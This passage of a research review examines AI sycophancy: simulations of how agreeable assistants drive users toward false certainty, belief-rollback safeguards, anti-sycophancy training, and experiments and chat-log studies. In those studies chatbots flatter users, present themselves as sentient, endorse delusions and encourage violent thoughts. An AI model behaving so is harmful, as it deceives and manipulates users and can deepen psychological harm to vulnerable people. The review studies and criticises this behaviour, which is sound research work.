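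Beaumaster and Schrater add "friction", some form of resistance to the user's growing certainty, to tell truth-seekers from validation-seekers. They assume that both types get a value v from the conversation, and that friction of size F reduces it by 0.2F for a truth-seeker and 0.8F for a validation-seeker. The truth-seeker tolerates friction as long as F is below 5v (v − 0.2F > 0), while the validation-seeker resists it once F is above 1.25v (v − 0.8F < 0). Friction between 1.25v and 5v therefore separates the two types, but only because they assume it reduces the value more for validation-seekers.

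The system monitors the user's credences during the conversation. When her uncertainty is collapsing while her confidence rises, it moves her beliefs 30% of the way back towards complete uncertainty. It also saves a copy of her beliefs whenever they appear stable and not too certain. If she repeatedly resists these corrections, the system classes her as a validation-seeker and restores the last saved copy.

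They tested this on simulated Bayesian users, first with a simulated assistant that was sycophantic 90% of the time and then with OpenAI's GPT-4o, under instructions that made it highly sycophantic. The table gives the share of users who became more than 90% sure of the suspicion (Chandra and colleagues used a threshold of 99%). There are two sets of results for GPT-4o because about two fifths of its replies neither clearly confirmed nor denied the suspicion.

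| Safeguard | Simulated assistant | GPT-4o, unclear replies counted as agreement | GPT-4o, unclear replies not counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 100% | 55.8% |
| Friction only | 16.6% | 47% | 0% |
| Friction and rollback | 9.0% | 16.5% | 37.0% |
| Continuous friction | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The fall from 100% to 16.5% depends heavily on whether vague replies count as agreement. If they don't, rollback helps much less, and friction alone works better. GPT-4o caused almost no such errors when it wasn't instructed to be sycophantic.

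A controller that applied friction continuously, in proportion to estimated risk, had a perfect score. But its users finished with an average credence of 0.50, because it stopped their beliefs from moving far in any direction. The controller has no information about which beliefs are true, so it can prevent all confident error only by also preventing confident knowledge. Beaumaster and Schrater call this a trivial solution. They propose that researchers always report users' average final credence and treat a value between 0.45 and 0.55 as a sign that learning has stopped.

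The warning is sound, but the proposed test is poor because an average near 0.50 can also come from users who have become certain of opposite views. With no safeguard, the average was 0.54, inside the suspect range, although more than half the users had become nearly certain. Delusion can also pass the test as learning. With GPT-4o and rollback, users ended with an average credence of 0.82 in the suspicion encouraged by the assistant, and this counted as a pass. It would be better to report how many users become confident of the truth and how many become confident of a falsehood.

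The simulation could also read and overwrite a user's credences directly. A real assistant can only talk to her, and an ideal Bayesian would not move towards 50% merely because someone wanted her to. Nobody has shown what an assistant could say to produce the same effect.

Even if rollback worked on people, someone would have to decide when to use it. The system interrupts true convictions as readily as false ones, so a woman whose neighbor really is watching her could lose a correct belief. It is also bad at telling users apart, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Beaumaster and Schrater acknowledge that a company could define "healthy" beliefs to suit itself and apply friction only to conclusions it disliked. They recommend telling users that the system is monitoring their beliefs.

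Disclosure seems too weak a condition for something this intrusive. A company that profits from the conversation has a conflict of interest, and a government would have an even more worrying one. The user has the best claim to decide, but someone in the middle of a delusion would probably refuse. She could agree in advance to a milder version, in which the assistant reminds her what she believed two weeks ago and lists what she has heard since. That would give her a reason to reconsider while leaving the decision to her.

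### Training and prompting against sycophancy

Other methods make the assistant less sycophantic, but there is no theorem about what its users will come to believe. One is to hide the user's opinion from the part of the system that answers. Dubois and colleagues wrote 40 questions on debatable topics and turned each into matching statements, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Three models showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions but much more when responding to the statements. Having a model rewrite a statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

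In the vaccine example, the assistant can't support a view the user hasn't told it. If it then picks facts without regard to what they show, she is as well protected as under the impartial policy. But even if she hides her view, the assistant could pick a side at random each day and choose the best of ten headlines for it. A naive user who starts at 50% would then have about a 46% chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood before she becomes 99% sure of the truth.

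*SWAY* (2026) reports that telling models to avoid sycophancy left it unchanged in some cases and increased it in others. Prompting them to reason about how they would answer if the user had taken a different position reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in most models. One model, Claude Haiku, overcorrected and leaned against the user when she expressed moderate or strong commitment to her view. Overcorrection is also a problem, because a naive user whose assistant always argues against her never settles on the truth.

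Developers can also change how the model is trained. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted. The model answers the same question many times, and each time it also predicts how its other answers will be distributed. An answer earns log(x̄/ȳ), where x̄ is how often it was given and ȳ is the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies. A second score rewards accurate predictions. For example, if 60% of the answers are "true" and the mean prediction was 50%, the answer "true" earns a positive score. The method needs no answer key, but it uses much more computing power than methods that need one.

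After this training, the model reversed 4% of its true-or-false answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough group of answers, a sycophantic answer earns less reward on average than an honest one. In their proof, an "honest" answer is one that matches what the model believes, even if that belief is wrong.

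If the 4% were the sycophancy rate of a fabricating assistant, it would be low enough to rule out permanent error, but about 1.4% of naive users who started at 50% confidence would still become 99% sure of a falsehood at some point. This comparison understates the risk because true-or-false questions test whether a model gives in to the user, not how it selects facts. A model that never changed a correct answer could still mislead a user by telling her only the true things that support her view.

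## Whether real users and assistants behave like the models

People in experiments behave only partly like the simulated users. In a number puzzle, those who talked to an ordinary chatbot rarely found the answer and stayed confident in their wrong guesses. But in a larger experiment with 30 kinds of decisions, a chatbot that favored people's initial leanings brought their choices closer together. Much of this conflict arises because the experiments compared the chatbot with different things.

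### A number puzzle with five kinds of feedback

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example suggests narrower rules, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, wrote down their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the other two. Each of the 557 participants got one of five versions of the chatbot.

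| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | Instructions to praise the participant, but none about sequences | 11.8% | not stated |
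| Confirming | Even numbers that fit the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The confirming chatbot is a factual sycophant, since its sequences always fit both the true rule and the participant's guess. The default chatbot was not instructed to support anyone's guess, yet its users did no better. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the two chatbots behave alike, and they report an equivalence test. But the test was lenient, because it treated differences of up to 11.9 percentage points in the discovery rate as negligible. That margin is twice the default chatbot's discovery rate.

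They predicted that more people would find the rule with disconfirming feedback than with confirming feedback, but the difference (14.1% versus 8.4%) was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that a disconfirming chatbot also chooses its examples based on the participant's guess. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but still fits "up by the same amount each time", so a participant can replace one narrow rule with another. Random sequences rule out many narrow rules at once.

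Dropout was uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If the most confused people left, random feedback would look more helpful than it was. But this could not explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would have been about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

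Confidence rose by 5 points among the default chatbot's users and fell by 57 among the random chatbot's users, a difference of 62 points. Since confidence can't go below zero, the random group must have started at an average of at least 57, so people were already fairly sure of their guesses after seeing 2-4-6. The default chatbot therefore mostly failed to correct certainty that people already had, although Batista and Griffiths write of "manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt".

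The participants moved in the directions that the model predicts, but they were far from ideal reasoners. Suppose the numbers go up to 20 and a naive user is undecided between "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". Of the 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, only 8 go up by two. If she thinks that sequences are drawn at random from those that fit the rule, 2-4-6 is 125 times more probable under the narrow rule, so seeing it should make her 99% sure of that rule. A single sequence such as 14-4-10 should then make her certain of the other rule.

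Real participants gave up their guesses when they saw random sequences, but most did not find the right rule. The model's user considers every hypothesis from the start, whereas a real person must think of the right one before any evidence can support it. People whose assistant never surprises them have no reason to look for another rule.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann studied choices instead of guesses about a rule. In March 2026, about 1,500 American adults each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes, depending on the task.

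The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leanings.

Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% favored the participant's leaning, and on average it agreed with participants and flattered them in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought participants' choices closer together. Without a chatbot, people who had leaned towards a higher choice ended up 1.03 standard deviations above people who had leaned towards a lower one. (A standard deviation measures how widely the choices in a task vary.) The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and the two groups moved towards each other by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee,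 showed even borderline evidence of polarization.

With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations favored the participant's leaning. That version did not significantly change the gap compared with no chat, but the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider than with the ordinary chatbot, so sycophancy did affect the participants.

The result is weaker as evidence about beliefs. Three of the tasks had only two options, so anyone who changed their choice had to move to the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with a measure of confidence, the estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also asked people how sure they were that the right decision lay above or below a fixed value, which was the experiment's closest measure of credence. On that measure, the ordinary chatbot brought the two groups only 0.05 standard deviations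 closer together, which was not significant.

Most experts had predicted that choices would move apart, the opposite of what happened. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that its sycophancy would push them apart.

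Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's advice also informs people. A person who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons to go the other way, so the 38% of considerations that oppose her view may matter more to her than the 62% that support it. Flattery may also make her more willing to listen, or she may have learned to discount it.

Several of their findings fit this account. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. The balance of considerations predicted changes in choices better than the amount of flattery did. Extra time to think does not explain the result, because the result depended on what the chatbot said. People were also not simply reacting against flattery. If they had been, more sycophancy would have brought choices even closer together, and it did not.

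The results also provide some support for Batista and Griffiths's concern. The more sycophantic chatbot increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

The simulations do not rule out convergence either. If a factual sycophant with two headlines stays below its 42% threshold for permanent error, two naive users who start on opposite sides of the vaccine question end up agreeing. If each user says she is 90% sure of her side, a single reply brings them closer on average when π is below 33%. If each says she is only 60% sure, π must be below 8%. The limit is higher for firm believers because contrary news lowers their credence by more than agreeable news raises it. At 90%, one contrary headline lowers a user's credence to 86%, while an agreeable one raises it only to 93%.

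### Political opinions

Polarization might seem more likely in politics, where people start with stronger views. In Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx's *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six unmodified models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel as a control.

The spread of opinions about each proposal rose slightly after the policy conversations, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rise was significant but not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. By contrast, when people had discussed the same kinds of proposals with each other in organized deliberations, both the spread and the partisan gap had shrunk. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why chatbots did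 not have this effect, but they did not test this explanation.

Across the proposals, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the human deliberations, and the travel group showed no such pattern. The models therefore did more than agree with users. A chatbot can inform people about policy without bringing their opinions closer together.

Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It used tens of thousands of survey responses to examine how popular chatbots shape conversations about politics. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the source of the data as the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. Burn-Murdoch found that Grok nudged people towards the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the center-left.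 All of them steered people away from the extremes, even when given a user's politics. They also almost never agreed with claims such as a link between vaccines and autism.

This is indirect evidence about users, because a nudge in what a chatbot writes is not a measured change in someone's opinion. An article in UnHerd (2026) also called the methods questionable by the standards of social science.

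Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a similar pattern in what chatbots write in Sweden. Researchers collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 political issues before the country's 2026 election. Most models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

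Like the propagandist in the vaccine example, a chatbot with a settled position near the center could bring both sides closer together even if the center were wrong, so convergence in politics is poor evidence of accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann provide better evidence of accuracy, because some of their tasks had correct answers and people came closer to those answers.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found that deliberately agreeable chatbots can make political opinions more extreme than disagreeable ones do. Batista and Griffiths report that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots also left people more certain of their attitudes and with higher opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes to the four divisive issues that Rathje and colleagues studied.

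### Personal conflicts

An agreeable assistant may do more harm when users ask whether they themselves behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Even one interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to take responsibility or make amends.

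Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments in detail in an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title. In the first, 804 people imagined being a person whom members of an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the forum. Those who read the endorsement rated that behavior 2.04 points higher on a seven-point scale of how right it was.

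In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those with the other chatbot. These conversations were closer to ordinary use than the first experiment, and the effects were smaller but still substantial. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

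Neither experiment had a group that decided without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the comparison chatbot persuading people that they were at fault. This seems especially likely in the first experiment, where the comparison reply told people they were at fault.

The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This is the kind of selection in the models, since a user can come to feel more justified because she hears only one side. But people also want to think well of themselves, and the experiments do not separate the effect of that wish from the effect of a one-sided account. Only the one-sided account could change the credence of a user who follows Bayes' rule.

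### How far the comparisons explain the clash

The experiments measured different things and used different standards of comparison.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | Default | Random examples | Far fewer found the rule, and confidence stayed high |
| 30 decisions | Ordinary | No chat | Choices moved closer together |
| 30 decisions | More sycophantic | No chat | No significant change in the gap |
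| 30 decisions | More sycophantic | Ordinary chatbot | Choices stayed further apart |
| Policy proposals | Ordinary | Chat about travel | Slightly more spread, but not significantly |
| Political attitudes | Agreeable | Disagreeable chatbot | More extreme attitudes |
| Personal conflicts | Sycophantic | Non-sycophantic chatbot | People felt more in the right |

Across the 30 decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot reduced polarization compared with no chat, while the more sycophantic one made no clear difference. If they had compared only the two chatbots, they would have reported that sycophancy polarizes people, as the experiments on attitudes suggest. In most experiments, making an assistant more sycophantic left people further apart or surer of themselves. The results differ on whether people would be better off with no assistant, and most of the experiments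 were not designed to answer that.

The number puzzle also lacked a group that received no further examples. People in such a group would probably have kept their first guesses with about the same confidence. If so, the default chatbot did little harm compared with giving no further examples, but a great deal compared with an impartial source.

The comparisons do not explain why the chatbot in the decision experiment improved people's answers where a correct answer existed, while the default chatbot in the number puzzle left almost everyone wrong. One reason may be that a chatbot can explain how to calculate a tax bill, which helps people whichever way they lean. In the puzzle, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, so a user whose examples all fitted her guess had nothing else to learn from.

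The subject probably matters too. Few people have much at stake in whether their first estimate of a tax bill was too high or too low. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may be more polarizing on questions that touch people's identity or self-image. This would fit the results on personal conflicts, although no experiment here used the same comparison groups for both kinds of question.

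These conversations were short. Participants in the number puzzle received two new sequences, those in the decision experiment typically received four or five messages, and those who discussed their own conflicts had eight rounds. Even the naive user in the vaccine example needs twelve agreeable replies to reach 99% confidence. The experiments therefore could not show whether a small initial effect fades or grows over weeks, and none tested whether people become nearly certain of something bizarre.

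The experiments also provide little evidence about which kind of user people most resemble. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did, which might mean that people learn from experience to discount flattery. But people who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI converged no more than those who did not. Similarly, in the experiment on photographs, accurate information about an AI adviser did little to change how people used its advice. Dorst's word-search experiment involved no assistant, and the chatbot experiments did not vary how clear the evidence was, so neither tests whether his account applies to users of assistants.

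### How sycophantic real assistants are

Real assistants almost certainly lean towards the user. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions.

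They found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. The comparison covers only models available by May 2026. It also covers only first replies, though an assistant might become more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions on personal questions 49% more often than people did. In an earlier version of their paper, the models sided with the user in 51% of the disputes where forum members had voted that the user was at fault.

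Sycophancy rates are also high in tests where the questions have correct answers, but they depend on what counts as sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths cite two such tests. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

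None of these figures directly measures the sycophancy rate π, which Chandra and colleagues roughly estimated at 50% to 70%. An impartial assistant also agrees with its user some of the time, so the rate of agreement overstates π. The decision experiment allows a rough correction if we assume that an impartial reply would divide its considerations evenly between the two sides and a sycophantic one would include only those that support the user. The ordinary chatbot's 62% would then correspond to a π of 24%, and the more sycophantic chatbot's 77% to 54%.

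A rate of 24% is well below Chandra and colleagues' estimate, and below the 42% at which a factual sycophant with two headlines can cause permanent error in the vaccine example. But it is above the threshold of about 17% for an assistant that fabricates or can choose from ten headlines. Real considerations differ in weight, and the thresholds change with the strength of the evidence, so we can't tell from the conversion whether a particular assistant is safe. But it suggests that an assistant that is modestly sycophantic in a short conversation could still pose a serious risk in a long one.

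Researchers also disagree about whether companies have a reason to make assistants more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as about 9% better and were more willing to use it again. In the decision experiment, however, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could be true if people prefer some agreement to none but do not want more than current assistants provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to roughly the level of sycophancy that users like.

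### Records of conversations that went wrong

Chat logs cover the long conversations that experiments leave out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had an AI model label the logs, then checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. The model's labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

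Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

The 80% figure must be compared with the rate of sycophancy in ordinary conversations before it can support the models. If the rates were the same, sycophancy would not explain why these 19 people were harmed and others were not. Signs of sycophancy also do not show how a chatbot selected its evidence, since a message can praise the user without giving her any reason to change her mind.

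*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, looks more closely at who influenced whom. It uses 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, who were recruited through the same support group and through contacts in the media. An AI model labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

Mehta and colleagues assume that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. They estimate the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and the effect of each on its own later messages. Their main evidence that influence runs in both directions is that the model fits the logs much worse when they remove the chatbot's effect on the user.

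A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot at first, but half of that effect was gone in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, so it was the larger of the two after about two turns.

| Influence | Turns until half of it has faded | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
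| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on her own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 3 times |

The odds in the table are converted from average effects that Mehta and colleagues report on a logarithmic scale. These averages take into account how often delusional messages occurred, so a strong but brief influence can have a low average.

The first two rows resemble the loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. The last row has no counterpart there, because the simulated sycophant is not designed to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Such consistency can make even a factual sycophant much more harmful, so the simulations may leave out an important part of what happened to these users.

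The order of messages is weak evidence of cause, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone is becoming ill for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Her messages grow more delusional, the chatbot goes along with them, and its messages then predict hers because both reflect her worsening state. The model adjusts for her earlier messages, but these may not fully reflect her condition.

Labeling errors could also exaggerate the influence. When the AI model labeled a user message delusional, a majority of three human raters disagreed about a third of the time. The AI model also read the three preceding messages before labeling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the AI model more likely to mislabel the user's next message as delusional, which would look like influence.

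The researchers chose the people in both sets of logs because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The logs are useful for studying what such conversations contain and how a delusion might keep going once it has begun. They cannot show how often chatbots lead to delusions, because they leave out people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. They also cannot show what would have happened to these 19 people without a chatbot, or with a less agreeable one.

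The logs also complicate the simulations' assumption that a user voices a view because she gives it some credence. According to Mehta and colleagues, some users seem to have begun with fiction or role-play and gradually come to believe it. An assistant that plays along with a story is doing what the user asked, and both may miss the point at which she starts to treat its replies as evidence.

A direct experiment would be unethical because researchers would have to try to induce delusions in people. Logs from unharmed users of the same assistants would provide a useful comparison, especially if researchers matched them by topic and length. Mehta and colleagues also propose replaying real conversations to new chatbots to see whether the chatbots recover after endorsing a delusion. This would put no one at risk, but it would test only how the assistant responds to the user, not how the user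 responds to the assistant.
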